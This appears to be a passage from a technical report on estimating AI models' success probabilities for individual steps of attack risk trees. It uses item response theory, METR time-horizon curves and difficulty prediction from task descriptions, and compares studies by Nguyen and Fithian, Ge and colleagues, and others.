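A risk tree needs the probability of a single step, which can be wrong even when the predicted average score is right. Suppose a benchmark has 80 items that an AI model solves 60% of the time and 20 hard ones that it solves 2% of the time. Its expected score is 48.4%. A fit that predicts 58% for the first group and 10% for the second gives exactly the same score, even though its prediction for each hard item is five times too high.

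Errors on single items cancel in an average if they point in different directions. But an analyst may use only one item from the benchmark in a tree, where its error doesn't cancel. Krumdick and colleagues reported errors on task averages because these are easier to interpret and closer to how people use benchmarks. This is reasonable for comparing AI models, but it doesn't show how accurate the underlying item probabilities are.

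### Whole benchmarks as items

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, treats each benchmark as a single item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fit these to benchmark scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the two-parameter formula with a benchmark score in place of the probability of success on one item. Because some AI models have scores on several benchmarks, an analyst can use the fit to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, such as an old one and a new one. The analyst could also use the fit to estimate a model's score on a benchmark it has not attempted.

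The index is much less informative about a single task. If the predicted score is 67%, the AI model has a 67% chance of success on a task drawn at random from the benchmark, but its chance on a particular task could be almost any value. For example, if every task in a benchmark has a = 1.5 and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, an AI model at ability 1 scores about 67%. It has an 82% chance on a task of average difficulty and a 5% chance on a task with b = 3.

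The spread of difficulties also flattens the benchmark's curve, which in this example is only about half as steep as the curves of the individual tasks. An analyst who used the benchmark's slope for a single step would underestimate how quickly success on that step goes from unlikely to likely as AI models improve.

The index could still supply the ability scale. If ten or twenty AI models with known index values had attempted a step, the analyst could fit a curve for that step against the index. The curve's precision would depend on how many models had attempted the step.

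### Few AI models, many items

Lalor and colleagues had about a thousand human answers per item, Li and colleagues had 18 results per item, and Wang and colleagues had nine AI models. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) used simulations to study how the number of AI models affects precision. With 100 or more models, the error in the item parameters fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. If the same rule held for smaller samples, 18 AI models would leave errors about seven times as large as 1,000 people would.

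Repeated runs of the same AI model count as one test-taker. Forty attempts give a precise pass rate for that AI model, but they can't be used to estimate the item's curve at other abilities. They also don't average out the AI model's peculiarities, such as an unusual strength in one kind of question, which related AI models may share. Takayama and Shimizu combined records for 6,544 AI model entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. When they plotted ability against average performance in one subject, AI models derived from Mistral formed a visibly separate band.

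On multiple-choice questions, the probability that an AI model assigns to the correct option is sometimes available, and it gives more information than a pass or a fail. In the simulations, adding 50 AI models with these probabilities to 100 with pass-or-fail results gave slightly more precise item parameters than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail results. This helps little with attack steps, because a long hacking task has no single correct answer whose probability an analyst could record.

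To check the effect of sample size on real data, Wang and colleagues removed one AI model at a time from their nine and refitted the curves. The estimated abilities changed by at most 0.08, and the median change in item difficulty was about 0.1. But 5% of the changes in difficulty were larger than a threshold of 0.34 to 0.52, depending on the kind of item, and the largest were above 10. The typical change was about three times what chance would produce if the one-parameter formula were correct. On this scale, a shift of 0.5 turns a probability of 5% into 3% or 8%, depending on its direction. A small panel can therefore rank AI models well and still give a poor estimate for a particular item.

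The number of AI models also limits how complicated the fit can be. In the same study, two-parameter and multidimensional fits matched the visible results better than the one-parameter fit, but they predicted the hidden results worse for all four kinds of item. A three-parameter fit did better only on harmful requests. Krumdick and colleagues, who had 55 AI models, benefited from extra dimensions. An analyst with a dozen AI models should probably use one-parameter curves, even though the slope matters a lot for hard steps, because a dozen results are too few to estimate it well.

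### Steep, saturated and contaminated items

A small sample can give a poor estimate of the slope, as with one programming problem in the data of Li and colleagues. Only 5 of the 18 AI models solved it, and those five have the highest estimated abilities. When every AI model that solved a problem has a higher estimated ability than every one that failed, a steeper curve always fits better, and only a penalty on extreme values keeps the estimated slope finite. The fitted slope, or discrimination, is 72.7, so the predicted probability rises from 10% to 90% over 0.06 units of ability. The typical standard error of an AI model's ability in the coding fit is 0.04, and an error of that size can change a prediction from 50% to 95%.

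When every AI model solves an item (a saturated item) or none does, the results show only that its difficulty is low or high. They don't determine its discrimination, which is the slope of the item's curve. Li and colleagues give the example of a coding problem that all 18 AI models failed, with a fitted difficulty of 1.57 and a discrimination of 4.4. These values imply a 7.5% chance of success at ability 1, but a different fitting penalty would have produced a different probability from the same failures.

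The exact difficulty of an item that every AI model solves matters little to a risk tree, because the probability of success is close to 100%. But a mostly saturated benchmark can no longer measure the ability of the newest models, so every probability that depends on that ability becomes less certain.

In the MMLU data of Takayama and Shimizu, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions have a fitted slope of zero, meaning that AI models with higher estimated ability did no better on them. This may be partly because the models had to choose an answer immediately, without working through the problem first. An item with a slope near zero has no meaningful difficulty, since the formula for the difficulty b divides by the slope.

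Contamination, where the answer to an item was in an AI model's training data, raises the item's curve most at low ability. If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 1, and 30% of AI models have memorised the answer regardless of their ability, the average chance of success at ability −1 is 33% instead of 5%. The curve then looks like one with a guessing floor of 0.3. A two-parameter fit has no floor, so it makes the item look too easy and the curve too flat, which overstates the chances of weak AI models and can understate those of the strongest. If only the newer AI models have memorised the answer, the fitted curve can be too steep instead. In both cases, the curve is a poor guide to success on new problems of the same kind, which include most attack steps.

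Li and colleagues detect contamination by looking for successes that the fitted curves make very unlikely. They tested this method by changing some failures of weak AI models on hard items into successes. With curves fitted to the original data, the method identified the altered results almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.995. It did less well with curves fitted to the altered data, because the false successes had shifted the curves. The method therefore works best with curves fitted to data from before a leak.

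A correct answer that was predicted to be unlikely can't prove memorisation. Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest-ranked AI model in its area, correctly answered a specialised medical question despite a predicted 3% chance of success. It may have seen the answer in training, but the question was multiple-choice, so it may also have guessed.

### Low predicted probabilities

The steps that matter most in a risk tree often have probabilities of a few percent, and these studies provide the least evidence about predictions that low. Li and colleagues plot observed frequencies against predictions in ten ranges, and the lowest range groups predictions of 1% with predictions of 9%. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all ten ranges, so it doesn't show the error for low predictions separately.

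Checking a narrower range of predicted probabilities takes many results. If a predicted success rate of 2% is right for 500 held-out pairs, about 10 of them will succeed. Ten successes are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 3.7%. Each random split by Li and colleagues has only about 1,080 held-out coding pairs across all probabilities.

Researchers also tend to remove the hardest items before fitting. Krumdick and colleagues drop any item that all the AI models in the fit failed, and predict that a new AI model will fail it too. This works well for average scores, but it gives the item a success probability of zero, and a zero under an AND gate makes the predicted probability of the whole attack zero. Yet 55 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 5% for a new AI model no more able than the others, and a stronger model's rate could be higher.

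The filter used by Wang and colleagues has a similar effect. If the best AI model passes an item 5% of the time and the others never do, the filter drops the item because no model's pass rate is between 20% and 80%. Such items add little to a ranking of AI models, but they most resemble a step that models are just beginning to complete. If a test of the step exists, evaluators can estimate the success rate from repeated attempts instead of from the fitted curve. At a true rate of 2%, 500 independent attempts give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

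## METR's software tasks: success probability as a function of human working time

An item response curve normally gives a probability only for tasks that AI models have already attempted, because their results determine each task's difficulty. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures difficulty by how long skilled people need for each task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, along with its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing.

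A risk analyst can use the curve to estimate a model's chance of completing an attack step without building a test of that step. If a specialist estimates that the step would take a person four hours, the analyst reads the model's probability of success off the curve at four hours. This works only if human time predicts AI success well enough, including on kinds of task that were not used to fit the curve.

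### From working time to a probability

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, the basis of most published time horizons, has 228 tasks: 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks and 5 research-engineering problems. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt the tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model works in a scaffold and attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

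METR then fits a logistic curve for each AI model, where t is the task's human time and h is the AI model's 50% time horizon:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the two-parameter IRT formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The difficulty is an input instead of an estimate, and each AI model, rather than each item, has its own slope β.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on this suite. Its published 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 with natural logarithms. The curve gives a success probability of 82% for a one-hour task, 66% for a four-hour task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 30% for a 48-hour task, though the last figure is pure extrapolation. The curve is shallow, since doubling the human time reduces the odds of success by only a third.

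An imprecise horizon estimate matters less when the curve is shallow. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. If the slope stays at 0.6, that twelvefold range corresponds to probabilities between 73% and 93% for a one-hour task, and between 38% and 74% for a 12-hour task. The one-hour range is narrow enough for an analyst to use, but the 12-hour range is too wide to be of much use.

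These probabilities describe a task drawn at random from those of a given length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% probability read off the curve mostly reflects uncertainty about which kind of task the step is, and a few trial runs on the step itself could change the estimate a lot.

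### Four ways to fit the same results

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families of similar tasks. They compared four fits to the data.

METR's original fit gives each AI model its own horizon and slope, for 52 parameters in all. The second fit keeps the separate horizons but uses one slope for all models. Barry had already tried this in a research note for METR (2026), leaving out one model's results on one task family at a time and predicting them from the rest. The shared slope predicted them better than any other curve tested. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope beats separate slopes on 11 of their 12 metrics, so they used it as their baseline. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' behavioural tests, the simplest fit was best at predicting withheld results.

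The third fit drops the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It replaces the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which may bend but never falls:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the AI model's ability and f is the spline, which all 26 AI models share. Barry had also tried a separate flexible curve for each AI model, but these did no better than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think sharing explains the different result, since one spline can draw on every AI model's results.

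The fourth fit is an explanatory IRT model, so called because it uses known features of a task to explain its difficulty. Each task has its own difficulty b, as in ordinary IRT, but b also has an expected value that depends on human time:

b = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect allows a whole family of tasks to be harder or easier than expected from its human times, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Both average zero, and their spread can vary with human time. Both are unknown for a new task from a new family, so the success probability is an average over their likely values. An untested attack step needs the same averaging, with the spread estimated from data rather than guessed.

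### Predictions for held-out task families

Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The fit used no AI model's results on the held-out families, so human time was the only information about how hard those tasks were. This is much closer to a risk analyst's position than the tests on general benchmarks, in which other AI models had already attempted the items. However, each AI model had results on the other families, so the test did not cover new models.

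The 12 metrics pair each of four scores with each of three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores are the Brier score and the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. At the 80% level, for example, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the AI model's 80% horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer task. One weighting gives every task equal weight, another gives every family equal weight, and the third is a compromise between the two.

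Both new fits had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 metrics. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the metrics score the same predictions, and the Brier score is an average of scores like the ones at 50% and 80%. The confidence intervals treat the 79 families, not the thousands of attempts, as the independent units. For most individual AI models, the 95% interval includes no difference, and Nguyen and Fithian say the evidence accumulates only in the pooled comparison.

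Two further limits matter for a risk tree. The metrics only rank the fits against each other, so a fit could score best on all of them and still give held-out probabilities that are off by 15 percentage points. The advantage is also clearest at probabilities above about 40%, while the hardest steps of an attack have probabilities well below that.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The spline rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 3 minutes.

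A sloping straight line can't follow the flat stretch, so it overestimates success on the shorter tasks there and underestimates it on the longer ones. Suppose an AI model succeeds half the time on every task between 2 and 30 minutes, and the old curve for that model has a horizon of 8 minutes and a slope of 0.6. The old curve gives 70% for a 2-minute task and 31% for a 30-minute task, when both should be 50%.

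The flat stretch also makes horizons in this range unstable, because a slight gain in ability can move the 50% point across the whole stretch. Going from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. For some of the six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

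Most of the gain in predictive accuracy comes from AI models in this middle range, many of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models in the data, the curves nearly coincide, so an analyst assessing a recent system would get similar probabilities from any of the curves. The correction matters more for weaker systems, perhaps a small open-weight model that an attacker can run privately.

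The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. Barry points out in a METR note that the suite has only about 230 tasks, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the results. The flat stretch may therefore be a feature of this suite rather than of 2-to-30-minute work in general, and an analyst shouldn't assume that attack steps follow it.

An analyst could also use the abilities from the explanatory IRT fit instead of human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than the new fit's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's plot may in effect have been measuring this ability. That supports using METR's results to rank AI models, but the analyst would still need a difficulty estimate for any new step.

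### Repeated attempts

Attackers can often try again, so a risk tree may need the probability that at least one of several attempts succeeds. As evidence about this, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that an AI model succeeded on all its attempts at a task or failed on all of them. About 60% would be unanimous if every run were independent and had the success probability that the shared-slope curve gives for a task of that length.

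Some of the extra agreement between runs arises because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for every AI model. The rest is specific to particular pairs of AI model and task, as when a model knows the one tool that a task needs. The explanatory IRT fit represents the first source by giving each task its own difficulty. It represents the second by drawing each pair's success probability from a beta distribution around the value that the model's ability and the task's difficulty imply. The number of successes for each pair then follows a beta-binomial distribution, whose correlation parameter sets how similar the runs' outcomes are.

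The next table shows how such a correlation affects an average success rate of 30%. The value of 0.5 is an illustration, not an estimate.

| Attempts | At least one success, independent attempts | At least one success, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 62% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 81% |

Five independent attempts, with a 30% chance of success each, succeed at least once 83% of the time. With the correlation between attempts, it takes about 160 attempts to reach 83%, because the 30% average includes many tasks that the AI model almost never completes.

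Which column applies depends on where the 30% came from. If evaluators ran the AI model many times on this step and it succeeded in 30% of the runs, new attempts under the same conditions are independent and the middle column applies. If the analyst read the 30% off a curve of success probability against human working time, the AI model might nearly always complete this step or nearly always fail it, and the right-hand column is closer. A simulation should draw the step's success probability once and use it for every retry.

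Correlated runs also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. At a correlation of 0.5, eight runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.8 independent results, so evaluators who want a better curve should usually add tasks rather than runs.

### Logistic or exponential?

A logistic curve in log time is a convenient choice, but nothing about AI models requires it. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole fit shallower. Barry's note reports that changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The same change nearly doubled the model's 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

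Barry tried several other curve shapes, including one with a ceiling of 99.5% and one from survival analysis, which treats a failure as a death. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Several of them predicted held-out task families about as well as METR's curve, so we can't tell from the data which shape is right.

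An exponential curve has a simpler rationale. If an AI model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, its success probability halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this with 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations of AI model and scaffold on 50 problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles. They took the human time for each problem from the five fastest people to solve it.

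Holmes and Schmitt grouped the problems into six bins by human time and fitted an exponential curve to the success rates in the bins. Across the 22 configurations with enough data, the median R² was 0.92. The half-lives were close to the 50% horizons from logistic curves. For GPT-5.4, for example, the half-life was 4.07 hours and the horizon was 4.28 hours. Holmes and Schmitt did not compare the two curves on held-out problems, and six bins are too few to distinguish similar curves well. They also left any bin with no successes out of the exponential fit, which removed the clearest evidence about low probabilities.

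The two curves part company exactly there. The table uses their fits for GPT-5.4.

| Human time | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 85% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 52% | 51% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 26% |
| 24 hours | 11% | 1.7% |

For steps of up to about four hours, the choice of curve makes no practical difference. For a 24-hour step, the logistic curve gives a probability more than six times that of the exponential curve. There is little data to choose between the two curves, because at most four of the 50 problems take longer than GPT-5.4's horizon. An analyst who needs the probability of a very long step should calculate the tree with both curves and report the range.

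The choice of curve also affects how finely an analyst can divide an attack. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.6, a single 12-hour task has a success probability of 50%. If the analyst splits it into twelve one-hour steps, each with a probability of 82%, and multiplies them, the result is 9%. An exponential curve gives 50% either way. Correlation between the steps would narrow the gap, but the estimate would still depend on how the attack is divided. METR intends its tasks to be coherent units that don't split easily into independent pieces, so the steps of a tree should also be units of that kind, rather than fragments or whole campaigns.

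In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limitations, Kwa points out that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit high and low success probabilities separately. As a result, better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human time, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. The whole suite has 228 tasks. Measuring a true probability near 1% for an attack step would presumably have similar requirements.

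### Difficulty first, human time second

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reversed METR's order by estimating task difficulty before using human times. It fitted an ordinary two-parameter IRT model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the fitted difficulties with the human times of METR's 170 original tasks. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26.

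This is good evidence for METR's central assumption, because the difficulties came only from AI results. It doesn't contradict the flat stretch, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a straight line can fit such a wide range well overall even if it fits part of that range poorly.

Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions matched the annotated time ranges better than estimates from two AI models given the task descriptions. On the hacking challenges of Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and twice the recorded time of the first human team or person to solve the challenge, but the R² was only 0.45.

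These tests held out only the human times, and the IRT fit included the AI models' results on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. A risk analyst needs the reverse prediction, from an estimated human time to an AI model's success on a step that no model has tried, and *BRIDGE* did not test that. An error of a factor of two in human time is also substantial in this direction. It equals 0.85 units of difficulty on the *BRIDGE* scale, which changes a 50% probability of success to 30% or 70% for an item with a discrimination of 1.

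The Cybench result also covers only challenges that at least one AI model solved. Liu and colleagues left out the rest because estimates of their difficulty would be unreliable. This is sensible for predicting human times, but it means the study didn't test whether the good agreement extends to challenges that no AI model in the study solved.

Their curves were markedly steeper for METR's tasks and SWE-bench than for MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions, and GDPval, a set of professional tasks from many occupations. Two steps that take a human the same time may therefore need curves with different slopes as well as different horizons.

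### Whose working time?

To use the curve, an analyst must estimate how long a step would take a human, and such estimates are rough even for METR's well-specified tasks. Barry calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With a slope of 0.6, a fourfold error changes a probability of 50% to 30% or 70%, and a probability of 5% to 2% or 11%.

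The curve already includes part of this error, because METR fitted success against its own noisy times, and noise makes a curve shallower. If the analyst's estimate is about as noisy as METR's, the published curve gives roughly the right average probability, and a curve corrected for noise would be too steep to use with that estimate. The correction does matter for the horizon itself, since Barry's rough calculation suggests that removing the noise would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

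A mismatch in whose working time is measured does more damage, because it shifts every step in the same direction. METR's times are for a competent person who is new to the problem, such as a freelance contractor. An experienced intruder who says a step takes two hours may be describing a task that would take METR's contractors eight. In the Project Euler data, GPT-5.4 has a horizon of 2.7 hours if the human baseline is the single fastest solver's time, and 107 hours if it is the average of the fastest fifty. Many of those fifty probably started late, since the website times solvers from a problem's publication, but the AI model's results are identical in both cases.

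METR also chose to leave failed human attempts out of the times, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate of the horizons barely changed in any of these checks, which is reassuring for forecasts of progress. But a risk tree also depends on the level of the horizons, unless whoever times the attack steps makes the same choices as METR did.

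The scaffold also shifts the curve. On Project Euler, GPT-5's horizon was 0.56 hours with a direct prompt and 1.44 hours in a more elaborate solving loop. Grok 4 Fast's horizon rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. The comparisons were not controlled. Some loops could also submit several answers and learn whether each was correct, which an attacker may not be able to do.

### Outside software

The curve for software tasks can be wrong for other kinds of work in two ways. In the first, human time still predicts success, but the horizon is different. Kwa reports in a METR note that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program through its windows and buttons, were 40 to 100 times shorter. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 40 times shorter there, its probability of completing a one-hour step would fall from 82% to 33%. An analyst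 can correct for this with a curve fitted to the right kind of task, if one exists.

In the second, longer tasks are only slightly harder for the AI model than shorter ones, and no choice of horizon helps. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on video understanding, where human time and AI success had a low correlation. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted success only weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa notes that even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and AI success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, although price ought to be a reasonable proxy for working hours. Kwa could not explain this.

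When human time is a poor predictor of success, the best estimate for a step of any length is close to the average success rate for that kind of work. An attack tree usually mixes kinds of work. Writing an exploit resembles METR's tasks, but persuading an employee to open a file and judging which of a company's records are worth stealing do not. Nguyen and Fithian's plot of fitted difficulty against human time is a simple way to check whether human time is informative. If the points show no slope, the curve should not be used to estimate probabilities.

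METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most real work and have clearer criteria for success. METR found that AI models do worse on messier tasks. A network that an intruder attacks is messy in this sense, so even a coding step may need a lower probability than we would estimate from human working time alone.

### Running out of long tasks

In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the Time Horizon 1.1 suite was nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a strong AI model fails only a few tasks, small choices have large effects on the estimated time horizon. Barry found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the Opus 4.6 horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes the model's high scores on the five research-engineering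 problems.

Saturation affects the long steps in a risk tree more than the short ones. A current frontier AI model's probability of completing a one-hour coding step is high on any reasonable curve. The suite contains no tasks comparable to steps of several days, so the probability for those steps depends on the assumption that the curve continues in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to assume this, since the curve could have another flat stretch or a steep one for longer tasks.

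On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. AI models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The reanalysis covers only the 228 earlier tasks, so its curve does not show how difficulty grows with human time on the new ones.

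## Coding tasks and rated task demands: predicting success on tasks no AI has tried

Outside software, the time a human needs for a step can be a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed at it. A description of the step gives much more information than this single number, such as what the attacker has to know, how many parts of a system are involved and how easily the attacker can tell whether an attempt worked. Several groups have trained statistical models to estimate difficulty, or the chance of success, from such information before any AI model attempts the task.

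### Difficulty from the text of a question

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, predicted the difficulty of ordinary test questions from their text. They used Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to turn each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A linear formula turned the embedding into a difficulty for the one-parameter curve. Their data covered 172 language models and 22 datasets. Judged by AUC, the predicted difficulties fitted the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way.

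They also predicted each AI model's ability from the amount of computation used to train it. When both the AI models and the questions were held out of the fit, the AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.84 for those included. An analyst could in principle use this method to place an AI model on the scale before testing it. However, developers often keep the amount of training computation secret, and it gives no information about the scaffold.

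The text of a test question usually contains everything that makes the question hard. But much of the difficulty of a practical task comes from the software the AI model has to work on, which the instructions may barely describe.

### Rating coding tasks

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to practical coding tasks from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro test whether an AI model can repair real software. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers varied command-line jobs, and GSO tests whether a model can make a program run nearly as fast as an expert's version.

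The researchers fitted one-parameter curves to published results to estimate each task's difficulty. They then held those difficulties fixed and trained a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict them from features of the task. For a new task, they used the regression's predicted difficulty as b in the one-parameter formula.

They tried two kinds of feature: an embedding of the task's text together with its reference solution, and a set of 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 read the instructions, the tests and the reference solution, and gave 12 of the ratings, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. For required knowledge, for example, 1 means basic Python and 5 means obscure or highly specialised knowledge. GPT-5.4 explored the software itself and gave the other three ratings, including one for the size of the codebase.

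The table gives the AUC on held-out tasks, where the regression had seen other tasks from the same benchmark.

| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate only | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Embedding | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ratings | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Embedding and ratings | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
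| Fit that has seen the answers | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The first row is the baseline, which gives each combination of AI model and scaffold its average success rate on every task, as if all tasks were equally hard. The last row comes from a fit that already included the results on these tasks, so it is a ceiling on what better difficulty estimates could achieve with this kind of curve rather than a prediction. The combined features close about half of the gap between baseline and ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third on GSO and Terminal-Bench.

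In a harder test, Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. The best AUC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.57) and 0.74 on GSO (baseline 0.64), with a ceiling of 0.91 for both. The ratings alone predicted best, and adding the embedding made the predictions worse. Ge and colleagues describe task difficulties predicted this way as a coarse first estimate.

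Even this improvement may come partly from better estimates of the AI models' abilities rather than from predicting task difficulty. The baseline used each AI model's raw success rate on the other three benchmarks, and that rate depends on which of them the model had attempted. The IRT abilities correct for this, so they would rank the AI models better even if every task had the same predicted difficulty.

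### The right order at the wrong level

Ge and colleagues report AUC, which measures ranking, but no ECE, Brier score or other calibration result in the main text or appendices. This omission matters most for a held-out benchmark, because nothing in the fit shows how hard its tasks are overall.

The average fitted difficulty is 0.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.9 on GSO. Suppose a regression ranked GSO's tasks well by difficulty but predicted an average difficulty of 0.4. For an AI model with an ability of 2, it would predict an 83% chance of success on an average GSO task, whereas the fitted difficulty implies 29%. Correcting the average would not change the AUC on GSO, because AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked.

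The main analysis of Terminal-Bench counted a task as solved if at least half of an AI model's attempts at it succeeded. An AI model that succeeds twice in five attempts therefore counts as failing, although a 40% success rate would matter a great deal in a risk tree. A risk analyst should use the version of the analysis that counts every attempt separately, in which Ge and colleagues obtained similar AUCs for their predictions.

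In a follow-up, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) argue that AUC makes difficulty predictions look better than they are, even as a measure of ranking. They collected results on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks covering cybersecurity and other areas. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.72, giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.81, and using the fitted difficulties produced 0.94. The 0.72 is well above 0.5 because the calculation pools strong and weak AI models. A randomly chosen success is more likely than a randomly chosen failure to come from a strong model, so even a prediction that ignores the task ranks most such pairs correctly.

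Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how closely the order of predicted difficulties matched the order of fitted difficulties within each benchmark. Their features included embeddings, the length of the description and a measure of uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about a task without attempting it, then had smaller language models predict that text word by word. Tasks tended to be harder when the smaller models' predictions were less certain.

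With all features combined, the rank correlation was 0.40 when the regression's training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when the whole benchmark was held out. Description length alone gave 0.10 on held-out benchmarks. These correlations may understate what is possible on coding tasks, because the features did not include reference solutions, but they are still a better guide than AUC to how well a description predicts difficulty.

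### How much uncertainty a description removes

Suppose the difficulties of one kind of attack step have a standard deviation of 2. If we treat 0.40 as an ordinary correlation, the prediction explains 16% of the variance in difficulty, and the remaining standard deviation is about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.23, the remaining standard deviation is 1.95.

As in the attack tree, ignoring this remaining uncertainty understates the chance of success on a hard step. If a step's predicted difficulty is 3 units above the AI model's ability, the curve gives a 5% chance of success, but averaging over possible difficulties with a standard deviation of 1.8 around that prediction gives about 12%. The analyst should therefore measure the regression's typical error on held-out tasks.

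A single attempt at a step can reveal more about its difficulty than its description does. Under the one-parameter formula, and assuming difficulties are normally distributed, one attempt by an AI model whose ability equals the average difficulty reduces the standard deviation of the step's estimated difficulty from 2 to about 1.6, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. Text-based prediction is therefore most valuable where building a test is expensive or impossible. It can also help the analyst choose which tests to build when only some can be built.

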